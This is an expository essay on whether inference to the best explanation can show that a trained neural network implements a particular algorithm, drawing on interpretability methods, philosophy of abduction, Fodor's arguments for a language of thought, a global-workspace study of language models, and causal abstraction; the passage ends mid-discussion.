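# Can inference to the best explanation show that a trained neural network implements a specific algorithm?

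## What is inferred, and from what evidence

Researchers who study the insides of trained neural networks often claim that a network performs a task by a particular algorithm. For example, they might claim that a network adds numbers by the schoolbook method, which adds the digits column by column from the right and carries a one whenever a column passes nine. Nobody programmed that method into the network. The researchers infer it from the network's outputs and from measurements of its internal activity, on the grounds that it explains these observations better than any available alternative. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation, or abduction.

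Most such claims come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Papers in this field often present a small set of parts as implementing a task, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that these accounts can mislead when the papers leave out basic checks. Which checks matter depends on what exactly the paper claims. "This network adds by carrying" contains three claims of rising strength:

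1. The function claim: the network computes addition.
2. The compact-algorithm claim: it computes addition by some algorithm short enough to write down and understand.
3. The specific-algorithm claim: that algorithm is carrying.

The specific-algorithm claim entails the compact-algorithm claim, which entails the function claim, so each claim is no more probable than any claim it entails.

Testing can sometimes settle the function claim. If the inputs are two whole numbers from 0 to 99, there are 10,000 pairs, and a computer can try them all. With two twenty-digit numbers there are about 10^40 pairs, so even the claim that the network adds covers more cases than anyone could test.

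The claim that a network implements a compact algorithm deserves more attention than it gets. Every network trivially runs an algorithm, its own long list of multiplications and additions, so the substantive claim is that the algorithm is compact. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the field's goal as finding a "succinct algorithmic process" behind a model's decisions, and they add that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls it a guiding belief of the field that networks admit a mechanistic description people can understand, but a guiding belief still needs evidence. A network could also perform addition through thousands of overlapping partial regularities that no short description captures, and a researcher who compares only compact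 algorithms would not discover this.

### Function and algorithm

A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs. An algorithm is a specified sequence or structure of steps, with intermediate values, that computes a function. Many algorithms can compute the same function.

A loop can sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by starting at zero and adding 1, then 2, then 3, until it reaches 5050 after a hundred steps. The formula n(n+1)/2 multiplies 100 by 101 to get 10,100, then halves it, which also gives 5050. The two methods agree for every n, so you can't tell from the answer which one was used, but you can tell from the intermediate values. After fifty steps the loop holds 1275, which the formula doesn't produce when n is 100. A loop that counts down from 100 holds 3775 at the same point, so intermediate values can also distinguish the two loops.

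That is why evidence about intermediate values matters, but it isn't decisive. A program could keep a running total only to display it on the screen, then print the result of the formula. It would also pass through 1275, but wouldn't use that value to compute the answer. Showing that the program sums by the loop requires evidence that the later steps use the running total.

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard vocabulary for this in his book *Vision* (1982), using a cash register as one of his examples. The computational level describes what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, because addition suits the combining of prices. The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents the numbers and the steps by which it combines them, such as using decimal digits and carrying. The implementational level describes the physical parts. A cash register and a child adding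 with a pencil can use the same algorithm without having any parts in common. For a neural network, the function claim belongs to Marr's computational level and the specific-algorithm claim to his algorithmic level, while the network's numerical parts play the role of the hardware. Something like this separation appears in studies cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components carrying it out changed.

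"Implements" links the two lower levels. Roughly, a system implements an algorithm when its states and causal transitions realise the algorithm's steps.

### What researchers can observe

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly measures the network's error on examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error (the gradient) and makes those changes. This process favors correct outputs but doesn't specify how to compute them, so the designers of a network trained to add numbers have no special knowledge of how it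 does so.

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. It can show which function the network computes on the inputs tried, and it can also hint at the algorithm. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that success at a task doesn't establish how a network does it, but they recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which can be characteristic of one algorithm. If a network fails mostly on sums like 99,999 + 1, where a carry has to travel through every column, that is some evidence that it adds by carrying.

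We can work out from the weights exactly what arithmetic the network performs on any input. But the multiplications aren't labeled with the steps of an algorithm they might implement, such as carrying a digit in addition.

A probe is a small model trained to read a variable out of a network's activations, and it can show that information about the variable is present at some place in the network. For the adding network, one might train a probe to predict from a middle layer whether the units column produced a carry. Even if the probe succeeds, the network may not use that information to compute the sum. Hu and colleagues cite work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require, and other work in which a probe's accuracy did not track how much the information mattered to the model's behaviour.

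Ablation removes a component, for example by setting its activations to zero. It can show that the output depends on that component, but the measured effect also reflects how the rest of the network reacts. Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream. In artificial networks, later components can partly compensate for a removed one, by an amount that varies with the input.

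Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a network with those from another run. It can show that a difference between the two runs reaches the output through the replaced activations. Suppose a researcher thinks that a group of units holds the carry in addition. The sum 47 + 38 needs a carry from the ones column, and 42 + 31 doesn't. The researcher runs the network on 42 + 31 but replaces that group's activations with those from 47 + 38. If the network carries and the group holds the carry, the output should change from 73 to 83. Similarly, if ablation removes the carry, the output for 47 + 38 should be 75.

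Predictions this exact are much stronger evidence than the finding that the output changed. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance (changing the part changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the part does). They ask researchers to predict from the supposed role where an effect should appear and which quantities should stay the same. An ablation that turns 85 into nonsense establishes relevance, but one that reliably turns 85 into 75 and doesn't affect sums without a carry begins to establish a role.

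Even the 83 figure supports the claim of carrying only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three behind activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the measured output reflects the property of interest. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. Five took a validation score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions this requires, and three more did so in part. One coder judged these hand-picked papers, so the counts illustrate a habit but can't measure how common it is. An extension to thirty papers adds little, since its coders worked from titles and abstracts, which wouldn't contain such a section. Regardless of the counts, it takes an inference to get from what changed under an intervention to why the change identifies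 this mechanism.

### The form of the inference

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the term "abduction". In his schema, someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that A is true. In the adding network, the patched output is 83. That output would be a matter of course if the network used carrying, so there is reason to suspect that it does.

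Peirce's schema rightly concludes only that there is reason to suspect a hypothesis is true, because incompatible theories can each make the same fact a matter of course, as Dellsén (2024) points out in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*. For example, a flame would die in a vacuum if burning consumes oxygen, but also if burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, because a vacuum has no air to receive it. The schema supports both theories. Douven (2025) observes in *Supplement to Abduction* that Peirce's writings on abduction never mention a best explanation, and many scholars read him as describing how people come up with hypotheses.

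Gilbert Harman added the comparison between hypotheses in his 1965 paper "The Inference to the Best Explanation". On his account, one infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would, and one must first be able to reject the alternatives. He briefly listed what makes an explanation better (simpler, more plausible, explains more, less ad hoc) and said he would take the matter no further.

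Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, distinguishes two senses of "best" explanation, the likeliest and the loveliest. The loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. The claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely true but explains almost nothing. "The network adds because it contains an addition circuit" is the same kind of explanation. Lipton argues that "infer the likeliest explanation" would be empty advice, since people want to know how to tell which explanation is likely. He proposes that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

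Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, objected that a more illuminating explanation tells us more, so it can be wrong in more ways and is less likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) answers that this is obvious only when one theory extends another. For example, the claim that a network adds by carrying extends the claim that it adds, so it is riskier. A rival algorithm could instead round one number to the nearest ten and correct afterwards, computing 47 + 38 as 47 + 40 − 2. Neither the carrying explanation nor the rounding one extends the other, so the more illuminating of the two could also be the more probable.

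With these pieces in place, the inference runs as follows:

1. Evidence: the network has outputs, weights, probe results and responses to intervention E.
2. Candidates: algorithms A, B and C would each, if the network implemented it, explain E.
3. Ranking: A explains E better than B or C does.
4. Threshold: A explains E well enough to deserve acceptance.
5. Conclusion: the network implements A.

Textbook versions often omit the threshold. Lipton includes it because scientists sometimes consider every available explanation and accept none. Even with the threshold, the premises don't guarantee that the true algorithm was among the candidates, so the inference may select what van Fraassen calls "the best of a bad lot". A more cautious version, due to the philosopher Theo Kuipers, keeps the comparison but concludes only that A is closer to the truth than B or C.

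In a deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion. Given the weights and the input 47 + 38, a computer can deduce every activation and the output. But it can't deduce from those numbers alone that the network adds by carrying, because they don't specify which activations represent digits and which represent carries, so someone has to propose that interpretation and defend it.

Enumerative induction extends an observed pattern to further cases. For example, the network got 10,000 random six-digit sums right, so it will get the others right. Lipton sums up the principle as "More of the Same". Conclusions reached this way never include anything that isn't already in the evidence. A list of correct sums therefore doesn't by itself introduce the idea that the network computes a carry, just as a list of red-shifted stars doesn't introduce the idea that the stars are receding.

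Harman thought that enumerative induction depends on explanation, so that generalising from a sample is warranted when the generalisation is the best explanation of the sample. According to *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, this was his paper's main thesis. If the 10,000 test sums also appeared in the training data, memorisation explains the perfect score as well as addition does, and the score no longer supports extending the function claim to untested sums. In general, a new fact can overturn an abductive conclusion even when every earlier premise remains true.

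### What "establish" could mean

Inference to the best explanation never proves its conclusion, so it cannot show that a network implements an algorithm in the strictest sense of "show". Exhaustive testing can prove that a network computes a given function on a small set of inputs. With an exact definition of implementation, it may also be possible to prove that a small network implements a given algorithm, though people could still dispute whether the definition is a good one.

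High probability is what most readers will take a flat statement like "the network implements A" to promise. Bayes's theorem shows what a ranking contributes to it:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If carrying (A) and rounding (B) start out equally probable, and the patching result had a 90 percent chance under carrying and a 30 percent chance under rounding, then the result makes carrying three times as probable as rounding. Carrying has a probability of three quarters only if there is no third possibility. Dellsén holds that reaching high confidence by abduction is demanding, takes time and may not succeed. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* makes a compatible point from the history of experiments. Scientists often draw an explanatory conclusion before they have dealt with its rivals, and the conclusion may become warranted later, as further experiments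 rule them out. By that standard, a single interpretability paper can be good science without establishing that the network implements the proposed algorithm.

In the weakest sense, the inference only justifies relying on the claim for stated purposes. Dellsén counts deciding which theory to investigate next among the modest uses of abduction, and that can require little evidence. Williams and colleagues go further and propose judging ways of dividing up a network by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention, which depends on what the researcher wants to do. This is attractive for engineering, but it changes what is being claimed, because two incompatible algorithms can't both be what the network implements, yet each could be good enough to rely on for a different job. The justification also has limits that the sentence "it adds by carrying" leaves out. For example,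 having used the carrying account to predict errors on six-digit sums doesn't yet justify trusting it on sixty-digit sums.

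## The best-explanation argument that cognition is computation, and what carries over to networks

Philosophers had already used inference to the best explanation to argue that the human mind computes. The computational theory of mind holds that thinking literally is a kind of computation, and Jerry Fodor gave the theory its best-known defence in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Researchers who claim that a network implements an algorithm reason in a similar way, so it helps to know which steps of the older argument are sound and which still work for networks.

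### Fodor's argument

In 1975, Fodor claimed that the only "remotely plausible" models of cognition are computational. A computation has to operate on something, so these models presuppose inner representations, and he thought the representations must be structured like a language. Since "remotely plausible theories are better than no theories at all", he concluded that we are "provisionally committed" to a language of thought. The argument's slogan became that computation is "the only game in town". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* classes the argument as abductive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* uses the label "inference to the best explanation" only for Fodor's later arguments, which is reasonable, since in 1975 he was comparing computation with having no theory at all.

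The argument has a general conclusion, that cognition is computation, and a more specific one, that the computation uses language-like representations. A representation is language-like if it is built from reusable parts and its meaning depends on the parts and their arrangement. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts in different arrangements.

Much of the support for the view that cognition is computation came from the success of computational models in psychology. Noam Chomsky argued in 1959 that conditioning could not explain how a child learns grammatical rules from a finite set of examples and applies them to endless new sentences. Chomsky's followers described the child as forming and testing hypotheses about grammar, and Fodor argued that a child needs an inner language in which to frame a hypothesis. David Marr's work on vision extended computational explanation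 to processes that nobody can introspect, such as edge detection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* notes that few details of Marr's account survive in current vision science, though his three levels of explanation became something of an orthodoxy. Some of the success was therefore in how problems were framed, which is weaker evidence that cognition is computation than a series of confirmed models would be.

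Computation also seemed to solve the old puzzle of how a physical process can be reasoning. A machine can follow rules of logic by responding only to the shapes of symbols. For example, it can go from "A and B" to "A" by deleting everything after the first letter. This never leads from a truth to a falsehood, even though the machine understands nothing. So a physical system could reason by computing. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, showing that a theory is possible is weak evidence that it is true.

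Even the successful models usually did not specify an algorithm. In *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, Egan (2012) describes how theorists start with something a creature can do, propose a mathematical function, and explain how computing that function would produce the observed success. For example, a Tunisian desert ant can walk straight home from any point on a winding search for food, and the proposed explanation is that it computes the displacement from its current position to the nest. It could compute this by updating a running total after every step, or by storing each leg of the trip and adding the legs at the end. Egan allows that theorists may then propose an algorithm, but the algorithm needs its own empirical support.

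### Systematicity

In 1988 Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn offered a more detailed argument. Neural networks had become a serious rival in psychology, so Fodor and Pylyshyn could no longer claim that language-like computation was the only candidate. They argued that it was the best one because it explains a feature of thought called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

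Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by shared parts. If the thought that John loves Mary contains representations of John, Mary and loving, then a thinker who has it also has everything needed for the thought that Mary loves John. If each thought were a single unstructured symbol, a thinker could have one and lack the other. They made similar arguments from productivity (finite creatures can think an unlimited number of different thoughts) and from inferential coherence (a mind that can infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from a longer list of shoppers).

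The evidence is open to some doubt. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* points out that Fodor's 1987 version of the argument starts from the understanding of sentences, so it also needs the premise that understanding a sentence means grasping the thought it expresses. Some philosophers deny that language is systematic at all.

Other kinds of representation could also explain systematicity. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson proposed maps. A map that shows Boston north of New York can be rearranged to show New York north of Boston, yet a map has no smallest units that work like words. Maps are a less convincing explanation of abstract thought, but they show that structured representation doesn't have to be linguistic.

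Kenneth Aizawa raised a more damaging objection in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003). He argued that a classical architecture, meaning one that applies rules to language-like representations, doesn't by itself explain systematicity. Consider a system whose grammar allows only "John" as the subject and only "Mary" as the object. It builds "John loves Mary" from reusable parts, and the sentence's meaning depends on those parts and their arrangement, but the system can't build "Mary loves John". To get systematicity, we must add a rule that any name can fill either position. That rule then explains the systematicity, but a classical architecture doesn't require it.

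This matters because Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same complaint about networks. They accepted that a network could be designed to be systematic, but objected that one could just as easily be designed not to be. By that standard the classical theory fails too. Its defenders can reply that a grammar with general categories such as "name" is simpler and more natural than one with a restriction for each word. They may well be right, but the argument then depends on a judgement of simplicity, when it was supposed to follow from the architecture.

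### Two objections to the general conclusion

Having no rivals is weak support for a theory, since it may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough for them. In this case, rivals already existed. Researchers had worked on neural networks since the 1950s, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the networks entered mainstream philosophy only after David Rumelhart and James McClelland published *Parallel Distributed Processing* in 1986. Dynamical models, which describe cognition as continuous change, came later. So Fodor's premise that the theory had no rivals was doubtful when he stated it and untenable about a decade later.

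Fodor could answer that he asked only for a provisional commitment, and that science has to work with the theories it has. He never quite gave up this argument. McGinn, in *Fodor's RTM*, quotes a later book in which Fodor says that cognition consists of causal interactions among mental representations, or else "we really are entirely in the dark". The absence of alternatives is a good reason to keep working on a theory, but it gives us little reason to believe it, because we may in fact be in the dark. An argument for the theory needs to make that unlikely.

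The other objection is that a system can be modelled computationally without computing anything. Meteorologists simulate storms on computers, but nobody concludes that storms perform calculations. John Searle made a related point in 1980 when he remarked that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. A computer model that predicts how people perceive edges doesn't by itself show that their brains compute edges.

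There are two decent replies. The first is that a simulation sometimes reproduces the real thing. A simulated calculator produces correct sums, even though a simulated storm produces no rain. This doesn't settle whether thinking is more like adding or raining. The better reply draws on Egan, who ties computational explanation to the use a creature makes of the computation. Computing a displacement would explain how the ant gets home, whereas a storm has no task at which its success needs explaining. This gives us a reason to treat ants and storms differently, but it supports only a claim about which function the ant computes, not which algorithm it uses.

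Fodor himself came to think that computation explains only a small part of the mind. The thought that it's raining pleases a gardener in a dry spell but makes a hiker turn back. Its syntax is the same for both, and a classical computation responds only to syntax. Other philosophers dispute that this is a problem. If Fodor was right, a theory can be the best explanation of some capacities without extending to the rest.

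### The same argument applied to networks

Stripped down, the argument for minds runs as follows:

1. People can see, speak and think systematically.
2. Computational theories explain how they do so.
3. No rival theory explains it as well.
4. So cognition is probably computation.

We don't need this argument to show that a network computes, because engineers built it out of multiplications and additions and run it on a digital computer. The storm objection doesn't apply to that claim, but it does apply when researchers claim that the network implements a particular algorithm. Someone could write a program that adds by carrying and correctly predicts every output of a network, and the network might still not carry. In that case, the program would model the network as a weather simulation models a storm.

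Knowing that the network computes also doesn't help us choose between carrying and rounding, because both are computations. Fodor's evidence had the same limitation, because evidence for computation in general equally supports every computational theory that fits the data. A researcher who reasons "it must be computing somehow, and carrying is how one computes sums" mistakes the general conclusion for evidence of carrying in particular.

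Fodor claimed that no rival theory does as well, and the equivalent claim in interpretability is that nobody has proposed another algorithm. This claim is as weak as Fodor's and harder to excuse, because alternatives to the computational theory of mind took decades of research to develop, whereas anyone can think of several ways to add two numbers in a few minutes. The possibility that the network follows no compact algorithm is easily left out because it is much harder to spell out as a rival.

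Systematicity carries over better than one might expect, because we can look for the shared parts inside a network. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that real constituents are present whenever the whole representation is, and are the same in every context. In people, that was a conjecture drawn mostly from behaviour. With a language model, a researcher can record the activations for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", check whether the same pattern stands for John in both, and swap the patterns for John and Mary to see whether the model then reverses who loves whom. But behaviour alone is even weaker evidence in a network than in people. A network may handle both sentences because its training data contained both, in which case the data explain the systematicity without any shared parts.

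The evidence is what improves most when the argument moves from brains to networks. A researcher can record every activation in a network, run the same input a thousand times and change one number on each run. Neuroscientists record from a small fraction of a brain's neurons and can never return the brain to exactly the same state. Egan adds that the activity responsible for cognition is hard to separate from everything else a brain does, such as keeping the body alive. A network has no body to maintain, but even perfect recordings of it need interpreting.

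In one respect, networks are less like ordinary computers than Fodor's analogy suggests. People who disagree about which steps a payroll program takes can read its source code, where a programmer has specified the steps and named the variables. Neither a trained network nor a brain comes with such a specification. But we know exactly which outputs training rewarded and on which examples, and we know less than that about how the brain evolved.

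### A global workspace in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) tests whether a theory of the human mind fits a neural network. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars originated, holds that the brain contains many specialised processors working in parallel and outside awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them, and this is the information that people can report and reason with. The paper argues that something similar has emerged in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, but takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

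A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to this list at a given layer would affect what the model goes on to produce, on average:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average is over positions in a thousand prompts. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output weights gives one direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary, and adding more of that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point. This tool is called the Jacobian lens, and the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, typically up to 25, are called the J-space.

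The lens revealed concepts that Sonnet 4.5 used but never wrote. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call experiments like this "a dream for neuroscientists" in a commentary that Anthropic invited (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They also stress that nothing in the model's initial design or training explicitly called for a workspace.

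Gurnee and colleagues report three structural signatures:

- Workspace-like content appears only in a middle band of layers, from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model.
- Capacity is limited. About 25 directions are active at a time, and they account for less than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. When the model reads a list of unrelated words, only around six of them show up in the lens at any point.
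- The model broadcasts this content. In the middle band, the next layer amplifies these directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, also relays them. Disabling these heads cut the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept from 54 to 9 percent, and disabling random heads caused no such drop.

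Whether these signatures favour a workspace depends on what else would produce them. Suppose the model simply turns words into concepts, works on the concepts in a shared memory and turns the results back into words. Every model of this type has a shared memory by construction, namely the residual stream. We would expect a model that works this way to have a middle band of abstract content, and the paper concedes that the start of the band could be an artefact of the lens. Limited capacity isn't distinctive either, since many researchers already think that activations combine a few active features from a very large stock, with or without a workspace.

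The amplification is more surprising, but the way the directions were selected may explain some of it. The lens selects directions by their average effect on later output, and later layers presumably respond strongly to such directions. The comparison directions (random ones, rotated ones and the outputs of single neurons) weren't selected this way. A better control would use directions with equally large average effects that don't single out a word.

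The paper doesn't establish the features that would best distinguish a workspace from plain shared memory. It states that it has no evidence of encapsulated processors outside the J-space, and that the broadcast happens in a single pass through the layers, without the feedback loops found in the brain. It does test for "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The test fed the model a numerical blend of two country names in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and varied the proportions. Activations in early layers changed smoothly with the blend, but from about the start of the middle band they jumped to one country or the other. The main measurement didn't use the lens, so the lens can't have created the jump. Still, any network that has to determine which country a word names might switch sharply, and Dehaene and colleagues want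 clearer evidence that contents compete for entry.

The best evidence for a workspace is functional. In one experiment, the model was given a Spanish passage, and the Spanish direction was swapped for the French one. When asked for the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. If all these tasks drew on one shared record of the language, the swap should have changed the continuation too. Global workspace theory predicts this difference, because routine processing can bypass the workspace. But a simpler account predicts it too, in which the model uses one encoding of the language for looking up facts and another for writing.

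The prediction is also less risky than it looks. Gurnee and colleagues admit that it isn't always obvious in advance which tasks need the J-space, and they suggest that "automatic" tasks in a language model could be defined as those that don't need it. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. Researchers should sort the tasks into flexible and automatic before running the swaps, so that the claim can be tested. So far, the paper makes a good case that word-like representations carry a lot of the model's multi-step reasoning, but a weaker one that the surrounding architecture is a global workspace.

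Even strong evidence for a workspace wouldn't show which algorithm the model uses, since a workspace concerns where intermediate results go and which parts of the model can read them. One example in the paper does bear on the algorithm. Opus 4.5 was given the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the lens, 21 reached the top about 71 percent of the way through the model, 42 followed some 8 percentage points later, and 49 came at the end. Patching experiments confirmed that order. A model that multiplied out the brackets would have passed through 8 and 34 instead, so the result favours adding inside the brackets first, whether or not Claude has a workspace. The result doesn't show how the model gets from 4 and 17 to 21, and asking the model is unlikely to help. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it actually did.

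## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

So far, "implements" has meant only that a system's states and causal transitions realise an algorithm's steps. On a loose reading, every network, and even every rock, implements every algorithm. But if a network implements both carrying and rounding, no evidence can favour one over the other, and there is nothing for an inference to the best explanation to decide.

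### Triviality arguments

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton (a machine that moves by fixed rules among a limited number of states). One such machine alternates between two states, A and B, for seven steps: ABABABA. A rock exchanges heat with its surroundings, so its exact physical state is different every second, and over seven seconds it passes through seven states, r1 to r7. If "A" means "r1, r3, r5 or r7" and "B" means "r2, r4 or r6", then the rock also goes through ABABABA, and each state causes the next. In 1992 John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

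Putnam argued against the view that having a mind means having the right computational organisation, because a rock would then have a mind too. Similarly, someone could record a network's activations while it computes 47 + 38 and label them, layer by layer, with the steps of any algorithm that is short enough.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but exposes the need for a proper account of implementation. His account, which Egan sets out in detail, has two requirements that the rock doesn't meet. First, the transitions must hold for every state and input the algorithm covers, including those that never occur. Putnam's labels don't specify what the rock would have done if it had started in B. Second, the algorithm's state must have several components, each matched to a separate part of the system.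 In a machine that adds by carrying, one part might hold the current digit and another the carry. Changing only the carry must then change the next digit as the algorithm requires. Egan grants that an arbitrary object would almost never satisfy these conditions by accident.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) defended a weaker conclusion than Putnam's. He argued that, over a limited period, every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton's run, which is the series of states the automaton actually passes through. Even if he is right, this doesn't help explain a network. The claim that a network carries digits when it adds is partly about sums it hasn't been given, and a trace contains only what happened on one run.

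Egan adds a condition about use. People couldn't use a rock as a calculator even if its microscopic states happened to mirror addition, because they couldn't tell those states apart. Inside a network, the later layers are the users of a value, so it would be natural to require that they respond to it during a normal run, and this is what the more recent triviality arguments put in doubt.

### Causal abstraction

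Chalmers wanted the system's causal structure to mirror the algorithm's structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this idea exact, starting from causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A network fits this format, with activations as variables, and so does the schoolbook method of addition, with digits and carries as variables. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, for example by holding the variable at a fixed value.

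Let L be the detailed model (the network) and H the simple one (the algorithm). Two translations connect them. The map τ turns states of L into states of H, and the map ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L_i is the network under intervention i, and Run gives the values of all the variables when the computation finishes. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, describe the condition as a requirement that running and translating give the same result in either order.

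In the earlier patching example, patching a carry into 42 + 31 changes the network's answer to 83. Working out the sum by hand with the carry set to 1 also gives 83, so the final outputs match. The equation also requires the translated intermediate values to match under every intervention that ω covers.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task from animal psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. Two matching pairs get the answer yes, and so do two mismatched pairs. With four inputs A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, the obvious algorithm is a circuit called M:

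- B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- The output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal, and 0 otherwise.

They also describe a small hand-built network that implements M. Two of its units compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If x1 and x2 are equal, both units hold 0. If they differ, one unit holds 1 and the other 0. So B1 corresponds to whether the two units are equal, and B2 corresponds to another two units in the same way. Another layer has no counterpart in M, and the network's final output is above zero exactly when C should be 0. If we copy the values of the first two units from a run on (1,0,0,0) into a run on (1,1,0,0), the network's answer changes from 1 to 0, as it does in M when B1 changes.

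This network keeps each variable in its own group of units, which trained networks usually don't do. Suppose a network stores the carry in two units, h1 and h2, and later layers respond only to the sum h1 + h2. Neither unit holds the carry by itself, but if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis measures the sum and the other the difference, so the carry has its own axis. Something similar happened when researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs. Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of whole units matched M, but rotating the activations in a hidden layer revealed the match.

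By their definition, therefore, a system implements an algorithm if we can redescribe the system's variables using a permitted one-to-one translation, then get the algorithm by grouping the new variables and ignoring some of them. Whether a system implements a given algorithm thus depends on which translations are permitted, which the definition doesn't specify.

### Alignment maps and interchange-intervention accuracy

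For a network, the translation is called an alignment map, written φ. It takes the list of activations at a layer, h, and returns an equally long list of new coordinates, φ(h). Because the map is one-to-one, it can also be run backwards. The researcher assigns some of the coordinates to each variable of the candidate algorithm. To test the coordinates assigned to B1, for example, they would:

1. Run the network on a source input and record the B1 coordinates.
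2. Run it on a base input, stop at the same layer, and overwrite the B1 coordinates with the recorded ones.
3. Convert the coordinates back into activations with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.
4. Run the algorithm on the base input, with B1 set to the value it has on the source input, and compare the two outputs.

Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such trials in which the outputs agree:

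IIA = (number of matched interventions with equal outputs) / (number of matched interventions)

If a thousand interventions produce 930 agreements, the IIA is 93 percent.

Researchers rarely know the right map in advance, so they train one. In distributed alignment search, they pick an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, then adjust φ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs under intervention match the algorithm's as often as possible. They then measure the IIA on held-out interventions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers using this procedure mostly ignore how the intermediate variables would be read from the network and treat a good fit to the final output as sufficient evidence of abstraction.

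Egan argues that a claim of implementation is substantive only if we specify the system's causal structure independently of the computation it is supposed to implement. A flexible map trained to produce the algorithm's outputs is hardly independent of the algorithm. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much the map can do by itself.

### Two circuits with the same answers

Geiger and colleagues compare M with a second circuit, M*, which gives the same answers and also has two intermediate variables. D1, like B1, is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal. But D2 is the final answer, which M* computes from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies D2.

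M* could carry out that single step without comparing pairs, for example by adding up the four inputs and setting D2 to 1 if the total is even. This gives the right answer for all sixteen combinations of inputs. In that case, M* computes D1 but never uses it, like the program that only displays its running total.

Interventions can distinguish the two circuits. On the input (1,1,0,0), both output 1. Setting B1 to 0 in M flips the output, because the first pair then counts as mismatched while the second still matches. Setting D1 to 0 in M* leaves the output at 1, because the output doesn't depend on D1.

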